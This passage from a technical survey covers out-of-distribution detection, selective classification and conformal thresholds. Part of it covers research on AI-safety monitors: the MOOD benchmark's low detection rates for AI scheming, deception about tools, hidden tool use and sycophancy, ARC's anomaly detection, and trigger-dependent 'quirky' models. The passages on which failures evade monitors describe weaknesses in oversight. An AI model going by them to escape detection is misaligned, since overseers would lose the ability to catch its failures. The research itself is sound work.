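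Ruling out overlap is not enough to guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of detectors with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways a family of rules can sort a set of points. In ordinary classification, finite VC dimension guarantees that learning succeeds with enough data. Fang and colleagues also show that for detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels, far more than any sample could cover.

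Similar results have been proved for AUROC, which measures how well a detector's score ranks novel inputs above ordinary ones. Engineers can't guarantee that ranking, so the difficulty would remain even if they had a perfect way of setting thresholds.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Images are less arbitrary than the 3,000 types in the example, since an image that closely resembles an ordinary one is usually ordinary too. Garov and Chaudhuri state several versions of this idea as conditions under which detection becomes learnable. They distinguish between knowing that detection will eventually succeed with more data and knowing in advance how much data is enough.

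| Assumption about ordinary and novel inputs | Does enough data eventually suffice? | Can a sample size be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A known minimum distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known size |
| They do not overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known size |
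| They do not overlap, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and ordinary inputs have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The simplest method assumes that no novel input lies within a distance τ of an ordinary one. The engineers draw a ball of radius τ around each ordinary image in their sample and flag everything outside the balls. Under this assumption, the method catches every novel input. It also flags ordinary images farther than τ from every image in the sample, but these false alarms become rarer as the sample grows.

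The camera's distance score works in almost the same way, but the engineers chose its threshold to give 5% false alarms. The camera catches every novel image if that threshold is smaller than the true separation, but can miss some if it is larger. The engineers can't tell from ordinary images which is the case, because the separation depends on the novel ones.

The guarantee can also require an impractical amount of data. The proof covers the ordinary region with small cubes and requires enough samples to hit every cube that matters. In n dimensions, for a region of diameter R, it uses up to (2√n R/τ)ⁿ cubes. If R is ten times τ, that is 800 cubes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in ten. This is an upper bound, and real data may need far fewer samples, but the guarantee is of little use for inputs with thousands of dimensions.

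Smoothness works in a similar way. If the density of novel inputs can't jump, and is zero wherever ordinary inputs occur, it must be small close to them. Convexity means that everything between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary, so a detector can accept the region enclosed by its sample. This fails if most ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because joining finitely many points on the edge never encloses the rest of the edge.

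Fang and colleagues give a more abstract condition that applies when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ordinary distribution, a single detector comes close to the best performance on ordinary inputs and on every kind of novel input that might appear with them. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

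All these results assume that ordinary inputs in deployment still come from the same distribution as the sample. The conditions on novel inputs are in addition to this i.i.d. assumption. They may be reasonable in some cases, such as a factory camera that records only one product, but they concern inputs that nobody has collected.

The theorems describe the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, and that average-case analysis might explain more of this success. They also point out that a detector could do better if it had a whole batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. Some guarantees for abstention use such a batch.

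### What classifier-based scores measure

Natural novel images are unlikely to fall in a gap a millionth wide. But a detector can still miss novel inputs if its score doesn't reflect how they differ from ordinary ones. Many detectors compute their scores from a classifier trained only to distinguish the ordinary classes from one another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such scores can't determine whether an input comes from the training distribution.

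Some of these scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Both can fail on an input from a new class. A classifier trained on cars and trucks needs only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the classifier may confidently label it a truck.

Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats' because training didn't require the model to distinguish cats from dogs. The researchers scored the images by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of each class while allowing for how the features vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

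Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. To see how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both ordinary and novel images. It could not fully separate the two on difficult test sets. Even with the largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error was over 5%. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear rule might separate the images better using the same features. But real detectors, which have no labelled novel examples, did worse than the linear classifier.

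A detector must also weight the right features. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular set of novel images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. The best way to measure unfamiliarity therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which is a practical counterpart of the no-free-lunch theorem.

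Detectors that rely on uncertainty fail in other ways. Many ordinary photographs show several objects and could take more than one label, so the classifier is uncertain about them even though they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Images of striped textures were novel but made the classifier no more uncertain than ordinary photographs did. Across 14 models, uncertainty scores with a 5% false-alarm rate missed over 60% of novel images on average.

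They found even higher miss rates in a language task. A model judged whether one sentence follows from another with 96.3% accuracy, but it accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other data sets. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task with the same possible answers, so accepting its inputs may do little harm. The other, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences, and the model's three labels don't fit it.

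Several popular remedies help only partly. Training the classifier to be uncertain on a sample of outliers improved detection on most of the new-class test sets, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, but that uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, and in one experiment detection got worse with more training data.

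A model of how likely each input is under the training distribution also leaves out where novel inputs fall, although it seems closer to the right question. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow N(0, 1) and novel ones follow N(2, 1). A perfect model of the ordinary inputs rates large negative values as just as unusual as large positive ones, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A badly wrong model that places ordinary inputs far to the left does better, because it rates larger values as more unusual and the novel inputs happen to lie to the right. Its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible here.

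### New classes and new appearances

A test set of novel images often differs from the training images in more than its classes. If the photographs also come from another source, a detector may respond to the change in style and get credit for recognising a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) separated the two effects in *ImageNet-OOD*. They used ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ordinary data. For the novel data, they selected 31,807 images in 637 other classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K was drawn from, and checked by hand that these classes were really different.

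They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. One was the maximum softmax probability, a simple early method that uses the classifier's confidence in its top label. They compared new classes first with ordinary photographs and then with sketches of familiar classes. A detector of new classes should score the new classes as more novel in both comparisons.

| Detector | AUROC, new classes against ordinary photographs | AUROC, new classes against sketches of familiar classes |
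|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.263 |

In the first comparison, no newer method beat the simple one by as much as one percentage point. In the second, every detector scored below 0.5, so it usually rated a sketch of something familiar as more novel than a photograph of something new. The nearest-neighbour method, which is closest to the camera's detector, scored lowest. The camera might likewise flag a bicycle at night and accept a horse in daylight.

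Some of these responses to sketches are useful, because classifiers misread many sketches. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting an image as ordinary only if the classifier labelled it correctly. The simple method then scored 0.768 with sketches, and nearest neighbours only 0.472. So the sensitivity of nearest neighbours to style was also a poor guide to the classifier's mistakes.

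Detectors run on networks with random weights tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones. These networks had not been trained, so they provided no basis for treating one image as more familiar than another. Part of what the detectors measure therefore depends on the image and the network's architecture, not on the training distribution.

### Unfamiliar failures of language models

Testing a language-model monitor on novel failures is difficult because developers train their monitors on nearly every failure they know about. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on a restricted set of examples. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and seven test sets of failures withheld from training.

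They trained a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, and combined it with novelty detectors. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those of safe training conversations. Another used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The combined score was the guard's score plus a weighted novelty score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned the weight on the held-out failures.

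Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table gives detection rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
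| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average of all eight types | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

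Feng and colleagues report that the average detection rate over all eight types rose from 39% to about 45% with Mahalanobis distance, and to nearly 46% with both detectors. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model already caught about nine in ten. Over the seven held-out types alone, the average rose from about 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and 39% with both detectors. For a different family of models, a small monitor with novelty detection did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times its size. This is a real improvement at the same false-alarm rate on familiar conversations, but both averages depend on which failures the researchers included. On insecure code, the best method in the table caught 1.8%, close to the 1% of safe conversations that set off the same alarm.

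Feng and colleagues found some reasons for the differences. A sycophantic reply contains flattering language throughout, which raises its average perplexity, while a lie about a failed tool may involve only a few unusual words in a long conversation, which barely change the average. The activations for some novel failures also lay along the same line as those for familiar safe and unsafe conversations, so Mahalanobis distance helped less in detecting those failures. Training a guard on six of the held-out failure types sometimes helped it detect the seventh, but for most types that guard did about as well as pooling the alarms of guards trained on one extra type each.

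The benchmark also includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, which are novel but harmless. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, although its false-alarm rate on familiar conversations was still 1%. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate over all eight types stayed at 44.8%. This repair is easy once somebody has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless, but other kinds of harmless novelty would need their own checks.

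### Goals that fail in unfamiliar settings

An agent may learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing when the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A standard example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the far right during training. When experimenters move the coin, the agent still runs to the right and ignores it.

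In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. They compared several rules for when the agent should hand over to a supervisor. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules based on the agent's internal state triggered a request only after the agent had made a mistake.

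Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. The agent had never needed to look for it, since running to the right was enough. No score computed from that state could therefore detect the coin's new position, much as the features in Li and colleagues' experiment did not capture the difference between cats and dogs. A detector that scored the raw image might have done better, but it would also have responded to irrelevant changes in the scenery.

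### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can look for inputs that the detector misses, so good average performance offers little protection. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) proves a result that limits how much easier it can be to detect manipulated images than to classify them correctly. Many researchers had hoped detection would be the easier task.

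A classifier paired with a detector that can reject inputs is robust at distance ε around an image x if the pair accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects it or gives it that same label. One can use such a pair to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2.

1. Given an input z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the original system accepts. It outputs the label of that image. If it finds none, it outputs any label.
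2. Suppose an adversary has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. Then x itself lies within ε/2 of z, and the original system accepts it. The search therefore always finds something.
3. Any image the search finds lies within ε/2 of z, and z lies within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, the image lies within ε of x.
4. The original system accepts that image, so by assumption it gives the correct label. The new classifier gives the same one.

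The classifier is impractical because its search may have to examine an enormous number of images, but the result is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector is as robust as its designers believe, then a classifier with half that robustness exists. Tramèr re-examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any then known, which he took as a reason to doubt the claims.

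The theorem shows that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification if computing time is unlimited, but not that it is impossible. It also has little bearing on natural shift. An adversary searches the neighbourhood of each image for a change that fools the system. Snow is not chosen this way, and a snowy image may be much further than ε from any ordinary image. A detector can therefore catch most snowy images and still fail against an adversary.

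### Looking for unusual reasons

The detectors described so far look for unusual inputs or unusual activations. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed instead to flag cases in which a model behaves as usual but for unusual reasons. He called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

In ARC's standard example, a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training data, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, someone might take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The model would still predict an ordinary picture, but for a different reason.

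The proposed method starts with a reference set of trusted cases in which the model predicts a visible diamond. The researchers look for an explanation of that prediction. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the input if it does not.

ARC argues that, with this approach, people would only need to test whether the explanation still applies, without having to understand it. The approach might also help with a model that behaves well in training for one reason and badly in deployment for another, even if nobody knows in advance what the bad behaviour will look like. And it could ignore a harmless change in the inputs that a detector of unusual inputs would flag, as long as the reason for the prediction stayed the same.

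Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simpler form of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. A quirky model is trained to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another. For example, it might answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and wrongly when it contains Bob. The detectors used the model's internal features from the first, trusted context as a reference for flagging cases from the second.

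Some detectors separated the two contexts well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. They scored internal features statistically and did not produce the kind of explanations ARC has in mind, so their results only partly test the proposal.

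In the 2025 series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who worked on this research at ARC, sees obstacles both in finding suitable explanations and in using them to detect anomalies. The method depends on explaining the behaviour of a large neural network, which is an unsolved problem.

A good explanation would still have to separate harmful new reasons from harmless ones. Suppose the vault's owners install a new kind of lock. The diamond is still there, but it is safe for a reason that played no part in the trusted cases, so a strict test would flag the prediction. A looser explanation, such as "something keeps the picture of the diamond on the screen", would allow the new lock, but it would also allow a false camera feed. To choose between the strict and loose versions, the researchers need to know which new reasons are harmful, and the trusted cases contain no examples of new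 reasons.

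## How errors grow among the inputs the system accepts

A detector that cannot catch every novel input will let some through, and the classifier's errors on them add to its mistakes on ordinary inputs. Both count towards the selective risk:

selective risk = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted).

The denominator is the system's coverage, the share of inputs it accepts. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a procedure for bounding the selective risk in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers still use this procedure. For example, *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

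### Choosing the threshold

The procedure takes a trained classifier and any score that ranks inputs by confidence, and accepts inputs that score above a threshold. The score can be a novelty score with its sign reversed.

Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled images and the classifier gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate, k/n, may be low by luck. The procedure therefore looks for the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. This is the value b that solves

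Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n independent answers when the true error rate is b. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true selective risk exceeds b for less than a fraction δ of calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter bound is possible in this setting.

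The engineers also want to accept as many images as possible, so they have to try several thresholds, and the bound for each threshold has its own chance of being wrong. The procedure uses a binary search, which needs only about log₂ m thresholds for m labelled images, and divides δ by that number. With 1,000 images, it tries about ten thresholds, so the engineers allow each bound a 0.5% chance of failure to keep the overall chance at or below 5%.

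Here is how the search might begin if the target is a selective risk below 2%:

| Images accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.20% | 1.48% | Accept more |
| 750 | 4 | 0.53% | 1.67% | Accept more |
| 875 | 9 | 1.03% | 2.27% | Accept fewer |
| 812 | 6 | 0.74% | 1.92% | Accept more |

The remaining six steps narrow the choice to between 812 and 875 images. If the engineers had picked in advance the threshold that accepts 875 images, they would have needed no correction for searching, and the bound would have been about 1.8%, within the target.

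The published proof is a sketch that treats the ten thresholds as fixed, although the search chooses each one based on the results of earlier ones. Engineers can close this gap by fixing a list of candidate thresholds beforehand, as *Certify or Refuse* (2026) does, and dividing δ by the length of the list.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. They set thresholds on about 5,000 images, tested them on about 5,000 others, and used δ = 0.1%. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The error rate stayed below the bound for all six targets they tried.

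Much like the false-alarm guarantee, the bound is valid however badly the score ranks the images. A poor score may just leave the engineers with few accepted images or a bound far from their target. But the proof requires the labelled images to be drawn i.i.d. from the same distribution as the images the system will receive in use.

### A change in the mix of accepted inputs

*Certify or Refuse* writes the selective risk in deployment as

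R_Q = E_Q[η(X) S(X)] / E_Q[S(X)],

where η(x) is the expected loss on input x, here the probability of a wrong answer, and S(x) is 1 if the system accepts x and 0 if it abstains. With the classifier and threshold frozen, R_Q can rise because the system accepts more inputs on which the classifier is weak, or because the correct answers change and η rises.

Suppose the classifier at the crossing makes few errors on images of dry roads but many on images of wet roads, because of reflections. The reflections don't affect its confidence, so the system accepts 90% of the images of each kind.

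| Road | Share in calibration | Share in winter | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 60% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Wet | 5% | 40% | 90% | 8% |

In calibration, the selective risk is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.875%. In winter it is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.5%, four times as high. The acceptance rate is 90% in both cases, so an operator who watches only that rate would not notice the increase.

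The engineers could bound the error rate on accepted images in advance if they knew how far the mix might change. Wet images become eight times as common and dry ones become rarer, so errors on accepted images can become at most eight times as common. If coverage stays the same, the error rate on accepted images is at most 7%. Total variation distance, which is 0.35 here, gives a much weaker bound. Adding it to the probability that the system accepts an image and gets it wrong, then dividing by the coverage, gives about 40%.

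Another option is to calibrate separately on wet roads, though the engineers would have to know that wet roads were the problem. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser-based object detection, points out that guarantees for a subset become uninformative when it contains few examples. Of 1,000 calibration images, 50 show wet roads, and the system accepts 45 of those. Even if the classifier got all 45 right, the binomial bound at δ = 5% would be 1 − 0.05^(1/45), or about 6.4%.

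### When the correct answers change

A monitor that compared the winter images with the calibration images could detect the wet roads, but it would miss a shift in which the images stay the same and only the correct answers change.

Suppose that electric scooters appear in 3% of accepted images and that the classifier labelled them all correctly before the city decided to count them with bicycles. The city's decision immediately raises the selective risk from 0.875% to 3.875%. No monitor that uses only the images can detect this change more often than it raises false alarms.

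1. Without new labels, a monitor can use only the calibration data, the deployment inputs and perhaps some random numbers. The classifier's predictions, confidence and internal activations add no information about the new answers, because the frozen classifier computes them from the inputs.
2. Compare a deployment in which nothing changes with one in which only the correct answers change. The inputs have the same joint distribution in both. So do the calibration data, which the engineers collected before the change.
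3. Every statistic the monitor can compute therefore has the same distribution in both deployments. This includes whether it raises an alarm, and when.
4. If nothing has changed, any alarm is false. A monitor that raises a false alarm with probability at most α therefore raises an alarm with probability at most α when the answers change.

The argument holds for any number of inputs, so waiting longer doesn't help. It also applies to the novelty detector, which will keep accepting scooters at the same rate.

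In practice, when the answers change, the inputs often change too. For example, the city's decision might encourage more people to ride scooters. If d is the total variation distance between the sequences of inputs with and without the change, the probability of an alarm is at most α + d. A monitor can then succeed, but only by detecting the extra scooters. It would respond the same way if scooters became popular and the rule stayed the same.

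Estimates of the error rate have the same limitation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes covariate shift and derives a way to estimate a model's risk in a new population from unlabelled inputs. The method learns the expected loss for each kind of input from labelled data, then averages it over the new inputs. At the crossing, this estimate could rise as wet roads became more common, but the scooter decision would not change it. The engineers would need new labels for some of the accepted images, or other evidence about the correct answers.

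### The gap between real and ideal selection

Even when the correct answers stay the same, abstention helps only if the system tends to abstain on inputs it would get wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a real system with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the ideal system makes no errors until its coverage reaches a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy on accepted inputs is a/c.

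For Geifman and El-Yaniv's network, a is about 93.5%. At 96.0% coverage, the ideal accuracy is about 97.5% and the real accuracy was 95.1%, so the gap is about 2.3 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such gaps to five causes:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes be wrong.
- The classifier may be too simple to match the best possible one.
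- The confidence score may rank wrong predictions above correct ones.
- A finite sample gives imprecise estimates.
- Practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift, can add further errors.

One way to bound the effect of shift is to choose a family of functions and find the largest difference between any function's average value on the training distribution and its average value on the test distribution. Total variation distance is a special case of this measure. Engineers again have to know something about deployment to use the bound.

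Under their theorem, the gap with unlimited data and no shift is at most the sum of the terms for ambiguity, the classifier's limits and ranking. As written, this bound can fail for a very poor classifier. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for a random tenth of inputs and the classifier always outputs "yes". The three terms add up to 0.1, but the gap at 10% coverage is 0.9. The causes are still a useful checklist, but the formula doesn't reliably divide the gap among them.

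Recalibrating the confidence score often does little to reduce errors among accepted inputs. If the new scores rank inputs in the same order, the system accepts the same inputs at each level of coverage and makes the same errors. In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes, adjusting the scores with a single temperature parameter made the stated probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which does change the order, reduced the gap most.

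Rabanser and Papernot then tested selection under shift on two data sets. CIFAR-10C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity, and they pooled all 15 kinds at each level. Camelyon17 is a cancer-detection data set whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. They averaged results over five random seeds.

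Shift widened the gap in both cases, and on CIFAR-10C the gap grew as the corruptions became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot plot these results as curves, without numerical values. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and recommend combining it with a more robust ranking or a way to detect shift.

A wider gap does not by itself show that the ranking got worse, though. A system that accepts images at random has a gap of 5 percentage points at moderate coverage if its classifier is 95% accurate and 25 points if it is 75% accurate, even though its ranking is equally useless in both cases. The curves also compare systems at the same coverage, so they don't show how many errors a system would accept if its threshold were fixed before the shift.

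In a further experiment, Rabanser and Papernot measured the area of the gap over all levels of coverage for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model on a set of multiple-choice questions. The area was 0.107 for the full set, 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. The same model would therefore have a wider gap in a deployment with more of the noisy questions.

### Ranking inputs by the chance of a correct answer

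A confidence score can also fail because novel inputs arrive. The classifier at the crossing may be almost certain that a horse is a bicycle. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best rule for rejecting both novel inputs and ordinary ones that the classifier would get wrong. It rejects x when

a × (1 − probability of the most likely class) + b × (density of novel inputs at x / density of ordinary inputs at x) > c,

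where a, b and c depend on the costs of the different mistakes and the share of inputs the system may reject. They show that a threshold on confidence alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions, because it leaves out the density ratio. But that ratio depends on the distribution of novel inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore substitute an existing novelty score, or estimate the ratio using unlabelled traffic that contains both kinds of input.

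Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, rank inputs by the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c is the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w is the density of those it gets wrong. This ranking doesn't separate ordinary from novel inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that rejects the same share of correct predictions accepts fewer wrong ones.

Covariate shift changes how often inputs occur, but it does not change this ideal ranking. Let c(x) be the probability that the classifier is right about x, and let p(x) be the density of inputs. Then p_c(x) is proportional to p(x)c(x), and p_w(x) is proportional to p(x)(1 − c(x)). In their ratio, p(x) cancels, which leaves the odds of a correct answer, up to a constant factor. A change in the correct answers can change the ranking because it can change c(x).

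At the crossing, an ideal ranking would place images of wet roads below images of dry ones. In the simplest case, the system would reject all wet images and accept 90% of dry ones. Its coverage would fall from 85.5% in calibration to 54% in winter, but its selective risk would stay at 0.5%. The operator would notice the timer taking over more often.

Real systems have to estimate the ratio. Heng and Soh do this by comparing an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. They use nearest neighbours in one version and Mahalanobis distance in another, and they also combine the resulting scores with the logit margin, the difference between the classifier's two highest raw outputs.

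They tested the scores on ImageNet and on six shifted versions of it, mixing the shifted images with ordinary ones. The table shows some results for a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each cell gives the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. The number in brackets adjusts this rate for the classifier's accuracy, so that 0 means ideal selection and 1 means selection no better than random.

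| Score | Ordinary images | Mixed with sketches | Mixed with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 9.08% (0.542) | 12.3% (0.524) | 15.1% (0.328) |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.5% (0.643) | 14.1% (0.619) | 16.7% (0.389) |
| Logit margin | 4.83% (0.246) | 6.84% (0.234) | 12.6% (0.226) |
| Nearest neighbours, right against wrong | 4.60% (0.230) | 7.55% (0.272) | 12.1% (0.207) |
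| The same, with logit margin | 3.98% (0.187) | 6.13% (0.196) | 11.3% (0.175) |

Comparing correct with incorrect examples made nearest neighbours far more useful, including under shift. The gain over the logit margin alone was smaller. Across all seven test sets, the average error fell from 5.67% to 5.01%. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination had an error of 13.6%, only slightly below the 13.9% for maximum softmax probability.

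The best score in the table ranked images about as well after the shift as before it, judging by the adjusted figures. But adding corrupted images to the ordinary ones almost tripled its average error, from 3.98% to 11.3%, because the classifier was wrong more often. Heng and Soh's method improves the order in which a system accepts inputs, but it doesn't set a threshold or bound the selective risk. Engineers who choose the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure still need labelled data that match deployment.

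## Correcting the threshold for a known or tracked shift

Engineers without fresh labelled data may still know how deployment differs from the reference distribution, for example that night images will make up half of December's traffic. They can then give the night images in the calibration set more weight and keep the rest of the conformal procedure unchanged. If they can't describe the shift but find out afterwards which alarms were false, they can adjust the threshold as images arrive.

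### Weighted conformal p-values

Let w(x) = dQ/dP(x) be the density ratio, which measures how much more common an ordinary input like x is in deployment than in the reference distribution. For a new input x with score S, the weighted conformal p-value is

p = (total weight of calibration inputs that score at least S, plus w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration inputs, plus w(x)).

If every weight is 1, this is the usual conformal p-value. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the weighting in 2019. The reason it works under covariate shift is a modified rank argument, of which Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, gives a short version:

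1. Mix the n calibration images with the new one and forget which is new. Without shift, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to be the new one.
2. With shift, the new image comes from Q and the others from P. The likelihood that image i is the new one is q(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) over the other images. This equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) over all the images, and that product is the same whichever image is new. The probability that image i is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight.
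3. Sort the images from the highest score to the lowest and lay their shares end to end from 0 to 1. The p-value is the point where the new image's share ends.
4. The probability that p ≤ α is the total length of the shares that end at or before α, which can't exceed α. Ties only raise p.

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change p, so the engineers only need to know the relative weights. Step 2 multiplies densities, so in this form the argument assumes independent draws.

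### Day and night images

Suppose the calibration set has 90 day images and 10 night images, and half of the deployment images show the crossing at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights in each group then add up to 50.

Suppose four calibration images, all taken at night, score at least as high as a new night image. The new image's unweighted p-value is 5/101, or about 0.0495, so a detector at the 5% level flags it. Its weighted p-value is (4 × 5 + 5)/(100 + 5), or about 0.24, so the weighted detector does not flag it.

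Suppose every night image scores higher than every day image. Without weights, the detector flags an ordinary night image if it ranks in the top five among itself and the ten night calibration images. That happens 45% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 23%. With weights, the detector flags the image only if it outscores all ten. That happens 9% of the time, so the overall rate is 4.5%.

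Weighting also makes the detector much less able to flag night images. A night image that outscores the whole calibration set has a p-value of 5/105, or about 0.048, so the detector can't flag any night image at the 1% level, even one of an overturned lorry. It can still flag day images, whose lowest possible p-value is about 0.006. With the same mix of day and night, the engineers would need 495 calibration images before they could flag a night image at 1%, compared with 99 without weights.

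Statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For these weights it is 36, although the calibration set has 100 images.

### Weighting with little data

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) studies this problem. A common remedy is to multiply the new input's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the lower limit on p and keeps the guarantee, but it makes the decision partly random. A night image that scores higher than every calibration image would get a random p-value between 0 and 0.048. At the 1% level, the detector would flag it only 21% of the time, however extreme its score.

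Hennhöfer and Preisach propose replacing the weighted count with a smooth curve fitted to the weighted calibration scores. The curve extends beyond the highest calibration score, so the p-value can be very small without a random draw. But the guarantee then holds only in the limit of infinite data and accurate weights. With a small calibration set, the p-value depends on how well the curve describes scores higher than any in the set.

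The methods were compared on nine standard data sets, with 20 random splits of each and a target of keeping false alarms to 10% of all alarms. The weighted p-value without randomisation found no anomalies on five of the data sets, which each had between 106 and 703 calibration examples. On those five, the randomised version found 1% to 10% of the anomalies, and the smooth version found 12% to 42%. The smooth version's average share of false alarms exceeded 10% on only one of the nine data sets, where it was 11.2%.

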